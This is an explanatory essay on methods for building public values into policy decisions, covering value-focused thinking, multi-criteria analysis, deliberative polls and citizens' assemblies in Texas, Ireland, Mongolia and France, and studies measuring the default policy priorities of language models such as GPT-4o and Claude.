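In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney describes a careful way to construct values. Most people start with one or two options and list the pros and cons. Keeney considers this backward because it means looking for a solution before working out what it should achieve.

1. Each person, working alone, writes down everything they hope the decision will achieve. People who do this in a group tend to anchor on one another's ideas and produce a narrower range.
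2. Each person then tries to double the length of the list.
3. They look for more by considering particular options, consequences, goals and constraints. For example, they can ask what is good or bad about a road charge.
4. They turn each item into an objective, such as "shorten journeys to work", and ask why they care about it. Some objectives matter in themselves, and Keeney calls these fundamental. Others are only means to something else.
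5. An analyst combines the lists, and the participants use the objectives to invent better options.
6. The decision-makers state how much of one objective they would give up for more of another, and compare the options.

The fourth step prevents double counting. "Less traffic" is mostly a means to shorter journeys and cleaner air, so an analyst who scored all three would count the same benefits twice and make the charge look better than it is. The step can also bring out neglected concerns. Keeney writes in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people who set air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million, whereas stakeholders would also have mentioned health, visibility and jobs.

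The fifth step may be the most useful to an official. If participants ask what would make the road charge fairer, they will soon think of a discount for low-income drivers or of spending the revenue on buses, which gives the city more than two options. Gregory and Keeney describe this use of the method in *Creating Policy Alternatives Using Stakeholder Values* and report on a workshop in Sabah, Malaysia, where it was the basis for negotiations between several stakeholders.

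There is good evidence that people need prompting to identify their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students, who had all recently chosen a business school, to list what had mattered or should matter in that choice. The students then ticked every relevant objective on a list of 28 and matched the ticked objectives to their own lists. On average, the 62 who completed the exercise correctly had listed 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6. Seven in ten had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest.

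The list of 28 objectives may have suggested some of the ones students ticked, as research on constructed preferences would predict, but this is a less plausible explanation for those they ranked among their top five. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* reports that people came up with more objectives if they saw the names of categories, or if someone challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. An official could use either method in a consultation without suggesting particular answers.

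Keeney would collect objectives from everyone affected, including community groups and environmentalists. Combining their lists is easy because adding one person's objective doesn't require removing another's. The last step, making trade-offs between objectives, is harder, and Keeney leaves it to the decision-makers. Stakeholders can therefore have all their concerns included in the analysis but no say in how those concerns are weighted.

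### Analysis and deliberation together

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, recommends involving the people affected by a decision throughout the process. It recommends combining analysis, in which experts use replicable methods to answer factual questions, with deliberation, in which people discuss, reflect and try to persuade one another. Officials, experts and affected people first discuss what the decision is and which outcomes matter. The experts study those outcomes and report back. The group may then raise new questions or redefine the problem, and the experts return to work.

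A long dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, shows what can go wrong when experts start alone. Repeated risk assessments failed to convince many local people, and test burns meant to reduce uncertainty increased the controversy. Better estimates of the emissions could not have answered the worry that having an incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste, or the worry that by the end of the tests so much money would have gone into the plant that the government couldn't refuse it.

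In 1989, a power company began searching for a power station site in Florida. Consultants drew up weighted criteria and scored possible sites. The company's staff and an outside environmental advisory group discussed the results and told the consultants which criteria and weights to use next. After five rounds, they had one preferred site and two alternatives. The search is a good example of analysis and deliberation improving each other, but a weaker example of participation, because the company's own staff and advisers set the weights.

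The committee argues for involving affected people because governments should have the consent of the governed, residents often know things that experts don't, and people are more likely to trust a decision they had a part in. It also argues that analysis cannot answer some questions, such as whether losing one more wetland is worse than losing ten jobs. Analysts can find out which trade-offs people would make as individuals, but the committee thinks analysts should not make decisions that involve the values of a whole society.

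The National Academies committee's full procedure would be far too slow for routine decisions such as parking permits. For these, the committee accepts a simple standard procedure, provided that affected people normally help to design it and someone reviews it from time to time. Surrogates can raise the concerns of people who can't take part themselves, and this is the closest the people of 2060 could come to being represented. Some groups may need money from the organisers to cover their time, travel or technical help.

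In 1996, there was little evidence that participation leads to better decisions. The National Academies committee admits that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples or clearly defined success. A 2008 Research Council report found that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions when done well but has "done more harm than good" when done poorly, according to RCFP's *Research Council* (2008). FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the Council's conclusion that the power to define the questions is "critical".

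### Three groups and two options

If people still disagree after a good discussion, someone has to combine their values. Multi-criteria analysis is a common way to do this. The analyst scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends the method particularly where some criteria are hard to measure and several stakeholders' views may matter. These weights express how much each criterion matters, whereas distributional weights depend on who receives a benefit.

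In an invented case, a city scores two options, a road charge and a bus plan, from 0 to 100. The road charge gets 90 for time saved, 20 for fairness and 70 for air quality, and the bus plan gets 50, 100 and 60. Three groups accept these scores but disagree about the weights. With the businesses' weights, the road charge totals 0.7 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 79.

| Group | Time saved | Fairness | Air quality | Charge's total | Buses' total |
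|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 79 | 57 |
| Poorer commuters | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 46 | 81 |
| Residents | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 69 | 62 |
| Average | | | | 64.7 | 66.7 |

Two of the three groups prefer the charge, so it wins if each group has one vote. The buses win if the city compares average scores. They also win if the city chooses the option that is better for its least satisfied group, which is businesses under the buses, with a score of 57, and poorer commuters under the charge, with a score of 46. The recommendation therefore depends on a rule that the analyst chose, even though the groups have stated their values precisely.

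A vote doesn't reflect how much each group cares. The options differ by only 7 points for residents but by 35 for poorer commuters. Averaging takes account of that, but it assumes that a point means as much to a shopkeeper as to a commuter, which nobody can check. It also rewards exaggeration. If businesses claimed that only time mattered to them, their totals would become 90 and 50, and the charge would win on the average by four points. Exaggerating wouldn't help them in a vote, because they would still have only one vote.

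The analyst also decides what counts as a group. If shops and delivery firms were separate groups, each with the weights that businesses have now, the charge would have the higher average, 68 to 64. Giving each group influence in proportion to its size would avoid this, but the result would then depend on the groups' relative sizes. If businesses and residents had equal shares, the buses would win whenever poorer commuters had more than about 29 per cent of the total influence, which is their break-even weight.

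The weights are easy to misread. Residents put 0.7 on air quality, but the options score almost the same on it, so the charge's lead adds only 7 points to its total. Its lead on time saved adds 8, even though residents say they care much less about time. Some analysts rescale each criterion so that the best option gets 100 and the worst gets 0. If the city's analyst did that and kept the groups' weights, the charge would win on the average by 73 to 27.

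The UK government guidance deals with this through "swing weighting", in which each criterion's weight reflects how much the gap between the best and worst options on it matters. An analyst would ask residents how much they care about the difference between 60 and 70 for air quality in this city, because how much they care about clean air in general doesn't help to choose between these two options. This question is harder, and many residents would probably need help to answer it.

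The wider community may not accept a result that the participants agree on. In a review of Western Australia's freight network, participants accepted the outcome of a multi-criteria analysis, but much of the community did not, and the issue remained contentious, according to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases. The participants also proposed so many options and criteria that the expert panel needed extra time and resources to score them.

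### Scores from ChatGPT

A language model could take over much of that scoring. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate 13 local climate policies from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. Nine of the criteria concerned quality of life, such as health, convenience and aesthetics, and the other two were cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. GPT-4 also generated reasons for each score. For example, it rated a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 for adaptation on the grounds that the ban would clean the air but do nothing about heat or flooding.

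The researchers weighted all 11 criteria equally and ranked the policies with a standard formula that favours options close to an ideal one and far from the worst. They also ranked the policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria alone, and compared the result with a ranking based on scores for those nine from members of their own research group at the University of Pennsylvania, mostly students and a few faculty. The two rankings shared 11 policies and had the same top four, which included safer streets and nature-based schemes such as wetlands. Bina and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's scores are a credible starting point for deliberation, given some checking.

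Across the seven shared policies below the top four, the correlation between the two rankings is exactly zero. The students and faculty ranked schemes to rescue surplus food fifth of the 11 and congestion charges last, while GPT-4 ranked them tenth and ninth of its 13. A city deciding which policies to drop would have learned little from GPT-4's list.

No stakeholders scored anything in either exercise, so even perfect agreement would only have shown that GPT-4 scores policies as a university research group does. A newer model might do better on the facts, such as how much a leaf blower ban cuts emissions. But the choice of criteria and weights also had a large effect. When the researchers used only the two climate criteria, the ranking changed considerably and nature-based schemes came first. They included moral considerations partly because people kept raising them in interviews in Taiwan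 and the United States, but with equal weights on all 11 criteria, those considerations together counted for one-eleventh of the result, the same as aesthetics.

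## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

In the 1990s, the Texas regulator required electricity companies to take their customers' preferences into account when planning how to generate power. The companies tried open meetings. According to Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, the people who came were very well informed but quite unlike the customers as a whole, because most of them represented groups with a lot at stake. An ordinary opinion poll reaches a fair cross-section of people, but most of them have never thought about power stations and have to form a preference during the interview.

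Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies try to avoid both faults. The organisers invite people at random, give them information and time to discuss it, and then ask what they think. Both methods consult the public rather than organised stakeholders. A traders' association may help write the briefing papers or speak to the participants, but it doesn't get a vote.

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue and question experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, first described it in 1988. Participants don't have to agree. The result is a set of percentages, which Fishkin treats as an estimate of what the public would think if it could consider the issue in depth. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that studies an issue over several meetings and agrees on recommendations, usually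 by majority vote.

### How they work

The table lists the steps in two cases. America in One Room was a deliberative poll held in Dallas, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. The Irish Citizens' Assembly sat from 2016 to 2018 and considered abortion first.

| Step | America in One Room, 2019 | Irish assembly on abortion, 2016–17 |
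|---|---|---|
| Question | Organisers chose five issues, largely from a survey of what the public wanted presidential candidates to discuss | Parliament set the subject by resolution |
| Sample | 526 registered voters from a national survey panel | 99 adults, matched to the census on age, sex, class and region |
| Briefing | Arguments for and against 47 proposals, which opposing experts and an advisory committee checked | Papers from the speakers, sent out days ahead |
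| Experts | Panels of people who disagree | 25 professionals whom the chair considered impartial, then 17 advocacy groups |
| Discussion | Groups of about 13 with a moderator, over one long weekend | Tables of seven or eight with a facilitator, over five weekends |
| Result | Confidential questionnaire, repeating the one from before the event | Four ballots in sequence, decided by majority |

Coalition politics led to the Irish assembly's question on abortion. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018) explain in *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* that the minority government needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who had made addressing abortion a condition of joining it.

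The two methods also treat experts differently. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the Irish assembly, told a committee of the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, that she picked speakers she thought could give impartial facts, except on ethics, where members heard a case for each side. In a deliberative poll, experts with differing views sit on the same panel and answer questions that the small groups have agreed on. Participants can then see where the experts disagree, whereas the Irish members had to rely on Laffoy's judgement of who was impartial.

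The Irish members, however, had more say over the proceedings than participants in a deliberative poll. They asked for evidence on rape, fatal foetal abnormalities and Irish women who had travelled to Britain, and Laffoy found speakers on each. At the last weekend they questioned the draft ballot papers and agreed changes to the wording before they voted (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). Participants in a deliberative poll can't change the wording, because the questionnaire has to be the same before and after to measure how their opinions changed.

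The last step affects how much social pressure participants feel. Moderators in a deliberative poll never call for a show of hands, and participants can argue a point all weekend without revealing how they will answer. Assembly members have to reach a collective decision, so they have more reason to care what the other members think.

### Texas electricity customers

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies serving parts of Texas held deliberative polls. Each company telephoned a random sample of generally 800 to 1,500 people and offered them $150 to $200 to spend up to a weekend discussing electricity. About 200 people attended each poll. Committees representing consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users prepared the briefing papers, and every member had to agree that the papers were fair.

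Across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay something extra for purposes such as more wind or solar power rose from 52 to 84 per cent, though many would pay only a little. Luskin and his co-authors suspect that people had learned how much a couple of dollars a month could achieve. Participants did learn, since the share of factual questions they answered correctly rose by an average of 22 percentage points.

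Participants also became more realistic about renewable energy. After hearing about its cost and reliability at the time, fewer gave it the highest priority, but more wanted it included in the energy mix. Whether support appeared to fall or rise therefore depended on whether the question was about priorities or the mix. In Houston, the share who thought their company should use more renewable energy rose from 51 to 76 per cent, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

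The companies acted on the results, which they had paid for and which the regulator was watching. Luskin and colleagues attribute large investments in West Texas wind power directly to the polls, and *Listening to Customers*, from the US national laboratory NREL, credits them with helping to build 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity. Political conditions also helped. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* describes an unusual period of cooperation between the parties, with support from the Republican governor, George W. Bush, and leading Democrats in the state senate.

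None of the eight polls had a control group of similar people who answered the same questions without attending. The organisers reply that no big electricity story broke during any of the polls, so it is hard to see what else could have changed participants' minds. That argument is reasonable for electricity in the 1990s, but not for immigration in an election season, when news coverage could also change people's minds.

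### America in One Room

America in One Room had a control group of 844 other registered voters, recruited by the same survey organisation, who answered essentially the same questions over the same period without the briefing or the discussions. Participants rated each of the 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues were most interested in 26 proposals that split the parties badly. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of each party stood at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the other members who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26 after the weekend, and that the movement was statistically significant on 19 of those. The control group hardly changed.

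Republican support for the proposal to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and the average Republican rating fell from 7.05 to 4.72. Democrats already opposed the proposal, and their average rating fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap between the parties shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33 because Republicans moved further. Republican support for letting people who had arrived illegally as children stay under the DACA programme rose from 36 to 61 per cent, while Democratic support rose from 89 to 95.

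On both of these proposals, everyone moved in the direction Democrats already favoured, so when Fishkin says the weekend "depolarised" the parties, he doesn't always mean that they met in the middle. The definition even counts a proposal as depolarised if the gap between the parties widens, provided their averages end up on the same side of the midpoint.

People who start at 10 can only move down, so some of them would probably give a lower number the second time even without the weekend. Comparing their change with the control group's helps remove this effect, and almost all the shifts on immigration remained after it was removed. The comparison can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds, because participants were exposed to the briefing, each other, the experts and the hotel together. Fishkin and his co-authors cite earlier experiments in which people who received only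 the information changed little or not at all, which suggests that the discussion matters.

The new opinions may not have lasted. According to PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site of the Hoover Institution, participants moderated their attitudes in the short run but later returned to their old views, though they remained more likely to engage in civil society. A survey of both groups about a year later found significant differences in how they voted. An official who uses a deliberative poll should therefore treat it as a record of what participants thought after a weekend of deliberation, and shouldn't expect them, let alone people who didn't take part, to back the policy two years later.

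### Mongolia's law

In December 2015, 317 residents of Ulaanbaatar spent two days discussing 14 infrastructure projects, which the organisers had drawn from years of public meetings. Support for eight of the projects changed significantly, and nearly all changed rank. The city put all 14 into its legally binding official plan in the residents' order, with school heating first.

Parliament liked the result enough to pass a law in February 2017 that requires a deliberative poll on proposed constitutional amendments before members consider them. It was the first national law of its kind. The law assigns the framing to a committee of eight neutral members, which writes the questionnaire, picks the experts and reports to parliament.

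In the first poll under the law, held that April, 669 participants considered six possible amendments. Answers to ten of the 18 questions changed significantly. Support fell most for a second chamber of parliament, which the main opposition party had wanted, and for indirect election of the president, which the governing party had wanted. Parliament took up neither proposal and passed its amendments in 2019.

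### Ireland's assembly and referendum

The Irish constitution gave an unborn child a right to life equal to the mother's. The assembly voted by 87 per cent not to keep that clause in full. It then voted by 56 per cent to replace or amend it, and by 57 per cent for a replacement that would leave abortion law to parliament. Sixty-four per cent thought the law should allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and members also voted on time limits.

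In May 2018, the government put a similar replacement to a referendum. Voters approved it by 1,429,981 to 723,632, or 66 per cent, on a turnout of 64 per cent, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*. The 57 and 66 per cent figures aren't comparable, because members chose between several replacements while voters could only accept or reject one.

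It is uncertain how much the assembly contributed. Farrell and colleagues point out that opinion polls already showed strong support for a more liberal law. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, cite research in which voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for change. But people who follow politics closely may have been more aware of the assembly and more liberal, and Doyle and Walsh say that separating the assembly's effect from the underlying political trend would take careful work. The assembly may have influenced politicians more than voters, by showing them that 99 ordinary people could discuss abortion for five weekends without a scandal and favour reform at the end.

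### What became of the French proposals

After the "yellow vest" protests against policies, including environmental ones, that many people found unfair, the French prime minister asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to define measures that would cut emissions to at least 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They worked for nine months and heard experts with conflicting opinions, and dozens of specialists helped them with drafting, according to the International Energy Agency's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*.

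In June 2020 the members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate adopted 149 measures. *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations* reports that most passed easily, but only 60 per cent voted to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit the proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum, and he committed to 146 of the 149. The climate bill that reached parliament contained fewer than half, and some members told the broadcaster DW that they felt deflated.

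The later record is better. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, traced each recommendation and found that the government had implemented 20 per cent, and another 51 per cent in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to more detailed recommendations. Some of the proposals had not been part of the established political debate before the convention.

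The 71 per cent total depends on how much a measure can change and still count. If citizens ask for a ban and get a subsidy, their work has had some effect, but not the one they asked for. The publisher, the Knowledge Network on Climate Assemblies, also has some interest in showing that assemblies work. A broader review by the British research centre CAST, *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), concludes that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence so far, possibly because governments struggle to fit the assemblies' recommendations into the normal policy process.

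France has continued to hold citizens' assemblies. *French citizens' assembly calls for school reforms* (2025) reports that one on school hours adopted 20 recommendations in November 2025, including a school week of five full days. In 90 per cent of municipalities, the school week has four days, so the change would need new rules across most of the country. The government was slower to accept recommendations of that kind from the climate convention.

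### Where the organisers' framing enters

Participants are selected at random, but they usually don't choose the questions they answer. CAST notes that an assembly's format and focus affect its outcome, and that policy actors often choose both.

The remit has the most obvious effect. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to say how the country should meet its target of net zero emissions by 2050. Within that remit, members recommended a levy on frequent fliers and a ban on sales of new petrol cars by 2030 to 2035. The committees did not ask whether 2050 was too late or net zero was the wrong aim. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the results says the assembly did not recommend an earlier date, but that is weak evidence that the public is content with 2050, since the date was a premise of the members' task. The French convention met at the same time and made very different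 proposals (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), though its remit was only one of many differences between the two.

The options offered to participants can limit them just as much. Ulaanbaatar's residents could rank a project last, but it went into the plan anyway. Similarly, a city that asked a random sample of residents to rank three versions of a road charge would learn which one they disliked least, but not whether they would rather have buses.

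The Texas polls show how leaving a topic out of a briefing can affect the results. In the first three, the briefing papers and panels barely mentioned deregulation, but the questionnaire included a question on whether competition between electricity companies was a good thing. Support for competition fell in all three polls, most sharply in Shreveport, where it went from 0.58 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the time of the five later polls, deregulation had become a political issue and the briefing covered it properly. Support then rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by too little to be significant. The first three polls alone would have suggested that informed Texans turn against deregulation, even though the participants had learned little about it from the briefing.

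The choice of experts was controversial in Ireland. Enright (2018), a legal scholar at Birmingham, objects in *Symposium* that the assembly mostly heard about women who had sought abortions and seldom from them. Members listened to recordings of six women affected by the constitutional clause, but the organisers invited none to speak in person as an expert on her own experience, so members could not question them as they could the doctors and lawyers. A stricter test of impartiality wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as evidence.

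Organizers must also decide whose views count before they select participants at random. America in One Room drew its participants from registered voters, so undocumented immigrants and refugees waiting to enter the country could not take part in a discussion of what should happen to them. That restriction may be right for a country deciding its own laws.

### Small samples and low turnout

If 99 people were a perfect random sample, the margin of error on a vote would be about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 99), where p is the share in favour. For the 57 per cent who wanted to leave abortion law to parliament, that is about 10 points either way, so support among equally well-informed Irish adults could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 per cent. For the 64 per cent vote, the range is 54 to 74 per cent, all of it above half. For the full sample of 526 in Dallas, the margin is about 4 points, which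 is one reason Fishkin prefers larger groups.

Real samples are worse than this, because people can refuse. Only about 8 per cent of those the Texas companies tried to reach attended the event. Luskin and his co-authors admit that this is a concern. They compared the participants with people who had answered the first survey but stayed away, and the two groups differed significantly on only 6 per cent of the policy questions, roughly what chance alone would produce. That is reassuring, but the comparison leaves out the majority who never answered the first survey. Turnout can be higher, as in Mongolia's 2017 poll, where 85 per cent of those invited came.

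Ireland's citizens' assembly had trouble keeping its members. It needed 152 people to fill 99 places, and only 76 attended the first meeting and 73 the last. It did not pay members for their time. In early 2018, the organisers discovered that seven new members had not been recruited at random, and they had to declare that the results of some close votes on how to hold referendums were uncertain.

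### Group polarisation and the organisers' influence

Cass Sunstein, the defender of cost-benefit analysis, also argues that when people discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. He calls this the law of group polarisation. It happens, he argues, because most of the arguments people hear favour the side already in the majority, and because they want to fit in.

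Fishkin and colleagues accept that this happens in ordinary conversation but argue that their design blocks both causes. The briefing gives arguments for and against every proposal, moderators make sure the groups cover them, and random assignment mixes the participants at each table. Confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. The Dallas results support their argument, since Sunstein's theory suggests the parties would move apart. The defence applies less well to a citizens' assembly, where members know the group has to reach a decision.

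A briefing can still be slanted unintentionally, but *Citizens assemblies and mandate manufacturing*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, accuses climate campaigners of using assemblies to manufacture a mandate. It cites a 2018 report by the Green Alliance, an environmental group, which worried that most people didn't see climate change as an issue and recommended citizens' assemblies as part of the answer. The think tank argues that if campaigners choose a method because they expect it to deliver a mandate, the mandate isn't worth much. The motives of the people who proposed an assembly don't show that its members were misled, but the accusation is harder to answer when the assembly's remit takes the target for granted.

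The best evidence against the idea that results depend on a charismatic speaker or a particular moderator comes from eight polls in Texas. The polls had different speakers and moderators, so they should have produced different results if that idea were right. The companies used 231 experts, 141 of whom appeared only once, yet in the three polls with nearly identical questions, no opinion moved significantly in opposite directions in different places. This largely rules out charismatic speakers as the explanation. It is weaker evidence about the influence of anything all eight polls shared, including the basic design and the researchers, whose centre received fees from the "Deliberative Polling" trademark to fund its work. The deregulation results also show that it matters what the briefing covers.

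### Weak effect on law

Ireland's famous referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion are exceptions to how recommendations for constitutional change usually fare there. Doyle and Walsh, who sat on the assembly's expert advisory group, counted 28 such recommendations from the assembly and an earlier convention, three of which led to amendments. They argue that a recommendation succeeds if the public already has some interest in the change and if it doesn't threaten anything the parliamentary majority is deeply committed to.

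Even when a convention is a success, the government can choose which of its members' views to act on. Fifty-three per cent of the convention's members wanted to replace the constitution's ban on blasphemy with a ban on inciting religious hatred, and 38 per cent wanted to remove the blasphemy ban without replacing it. The government held a referendum on removing it.

Laffoy told the parliamentary committee that the assembly should not usurp the role of elected members and that its recommendations were "just that - recommendations". On this view, a government that rejects a proposal and gives its reasons has done nothing wrong. Doyle and Walsh add that an ignored recommendation can still be useful, because it exposes a gap between what the public and politicians want. Neither argument justifies a government's failure to respond at all. The Irish government had promised to respond to every recommendation,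 but by October 2018 it had not reacted to the assembly's work on ageing, referendums or fixed-term parliaments.

The results had more effect in Texas and Mongolia, where a regulator or a law had made them part of the decision process beforehand. Macron promised more but left the government free to decide later what "unfiltered" meant.

### What an AI adviser could copy

Balanced briefing is the easiest part of a deliberative poll to copy. An AI adviser can write the cases for and against a road charge and a bus plan in about two minutes. But the Texas papers were credible because the oil industry and the environmentalists had both agreed to them, and when a model checks its own draft for balance, neither side has reviewed it. An official could send the draft to a motoring group and a bus campaign and ask each what is missing. This would take days, which is still far quicker than an assembly.

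An AI adviser could also answer participants' questions. Irish members sometimes waited until the next weekend for evidence, and the groups in Dallas sent their questions to fact-checkers. A model could reply at once. There would be less risk of it steering people if the organisers published every question and answer, so that all participants worked from the same material. The questions would also be worth keeping, because if a third of the participants ask when the first bus leaves, the analysis has probably left out something important. Models can also moderate the discussions.

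The third practice to borrow is recording people's reasons, which an AI adviser might do better than polls or assemblies do. A deliberative poll yields precise percentages, but its questionnaires record little about why people changed their minds. The Irish assembly invited members to write down what else they wanted to recommend, and published their comments word for word beside the five extra recommendations that resulted. A model could group the reasons given in thousands of comments and link each group to the original words. It should keep those originals visible, because ChatGPT misread 29 public comments on Everett's development plan.

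No AI adviser can supply the legitimacy that comes from real people taking part. Even an assembly's claim to it is limited. The philosopher Cristina Lafont considers a vote open to everyone more legitimate than a decision by randomly chosen people. But the Irish members could demand more evidence, object to the wording of a ballot and refuse to recommend what the government hoped for. When a model generates 99 imaginary ballots, nobody has been asked for their consent, and no citizen can recognise any of the ballots as the choice of someone who heard the same arguments and might have been a neighbour.

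How much this matters depends on what the official wanted from the exercise. If the aim is to estimate what an informed public would think, as Fishkin's is, a sufficiently accurate prediction could in principle be enough, although someone would have to run real deliberative polls to check it. If the aim is to give the public a part in the decision, even an accurate prediction doesn't help, just as a perfect forecast of the Irish referendum would not have changed the constitution.

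## The priorities language models apply when nobody sets any

An official who has to brief a minister by Friday can't convene 99 citizens, and will rarely tell a chatbot how much weight to give each priority. The chatbot still makes a recommendation, and if it picks a road charge over a bus plan, it has in effect ranked time saved above fairness.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tried to measure these default priorities. The researchers gave models a trade-off without saying what to prioritize, had them resolve it many times, and inferred the models' priorities from the answers. The researchers had to choose the options, measures and groups themselves, and some of their findings look different after accounting for those choices.

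### Seven economic outcomes

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) ran a conjoint experiment, a method political scientists use to study voters. Respondents judge whole packages whose features vary independently, and the researcher infers from their judgements how much each feature counts.

In the prompt, the model was a minister or central bank governor of "Country X" deciding whether to adopt one of five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, freer trade, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. Staff had forecast seven outcomes over two years. Each forecast could take one of two values, which makes 128 combinations (2⁷) for each policy and 640 questions in all. GPT-4o mini answered each question 100 times with a number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

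Each outcome takes its worse value in half of the combinations, so its effect is the difference between two averages. Packages with high unemployment scored an average of 53, compared with 69 for those with low unemployment, a difference of 16 points. The Gini coefficient in the table measures income inequality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | The two forecasts | Points lost with the worse forecast |
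|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | A higher or a lower rate | 15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution rise or fall | 14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient 2 points up or 2 points down | 14.3 |
| Financial stability | Bank stress becomes more likely, or the system stays stable | 12.7 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP, or below 60% | 9.0 |
| Inflation | 5%, or near 2% | 7.1 |
| Growth | Rises by 0.5 percentage points, or by 2 | 2.9 |

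Chupilkin concludes that the models have what some may call a left-of-centre outlook, because they give more weight to jobs, the environment and inequality than to growth, debt and inflation.

The ranking depends heavily on the middle column. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the options are, as with the residents who cared about air quality when both transport options were almost equally clean. Chupilkin's two growth forecasts are only 1.5 percentage points apart, and growth rises in both, while the inflation forecasts are three points apart. Per percentage point, the effects on the score were nearly the same, at about 2.0 for growth and 2.4 for inflation. If the experiment had compared growth two points below the baseline with growth two points above it, the same sensitivity would have produced an effect of about 8 points, larger than the effect of inflation.

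Inequality gets extra weight because its forecasts use a large change. A four-point swing in the Gini coefficient within two years would be enormous for any country. The forecasts for pollution and bank stress give no amounts, so the model has to assume them. People want growth partly because it brings jobs, but these forecasts state unemployment separately, so growth counts only for its other benefits.

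The experiment shows that GPT-4o mini responds strongly to jobs and inequality without being told to, but not that it would rank them above growth whatever the amounts. Its responses also depended somewhat on the policy in question. High inflation reduced its support for a package by 13 points in the interest-rate decision but by only 5 or 6 in the others.

Chupilkin then put the stimulus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and calls the results remarkably consistent. Unemployment had the largest effect with every model, but the size of that effect varied, which can change the recommendation. High unemployment lowered a package's score by 42 points with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 23 with Gemini and 12 with Claude Haiku. Suppose one package has the better forecast for unemployment and the worse forecast for everything else, and a rival package has the reverse.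 If the effects simply add up, the first package scores about 4 points higher with Claude Sonnet 3.5, because the other six effects total only 38 points. With Gemini, the rival scores about 47 points higher.

### Dividing a welfare budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested how four models would divide a country's entire social budget. In April 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each allocated Spain's budget six times and Germany's six times. The prompt gave the total budget ($390 billion for Spain, $1.2 trillion for Germany), described the country's main problems and listed 72 spending lines in 12 areas.

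All four models allocated far less to pensions than real governments do. Spain's public pensions cost about 12.6 per cent of GDP, or roughly $189 billion on the prompt's figures. The models' average allocation would leave about $60 billion for pensions and all other spending on older people.

The table compares the models' averages with the researchers' benchmark for European social spending and with what each area would get from an even split across the 72 lines.

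| Area | Benchmark | Models' average | Lines in the list | Even split by line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 5 | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 11 | 15.3% |
| Children and family | 8–10% | 6% | 6 | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 7 | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 7 | 9.7% |

Part of the pensions gap arises because the benchmark has no share for education, while the models had to fund education out of the same total. If education took a fifth of the money and the rest followed the benchmark, pensions would get about 34 per cent. That is still more than twice what the models gave, so the finding holds, but the researchers' "factor close to three" is too high.

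The extra money for housing and jobs is harder to interpret. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pension commitments. But the prompt for Spain mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28 per cent, and the one for Germany mentioned housing shortages in large cities. A human analyst who read those descriptions might well have moved money the same way.

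The list itself may also have affected the models' priorities. Seven of its 72 lines concern housing, so an even split across the lines would give housing slightly more than the models did. GPT-4o's 8 per cent for pensions is also close to an even split. A list with two lines for housing and ten for older people might have produced rather different priorities, but the researchers used only one list.

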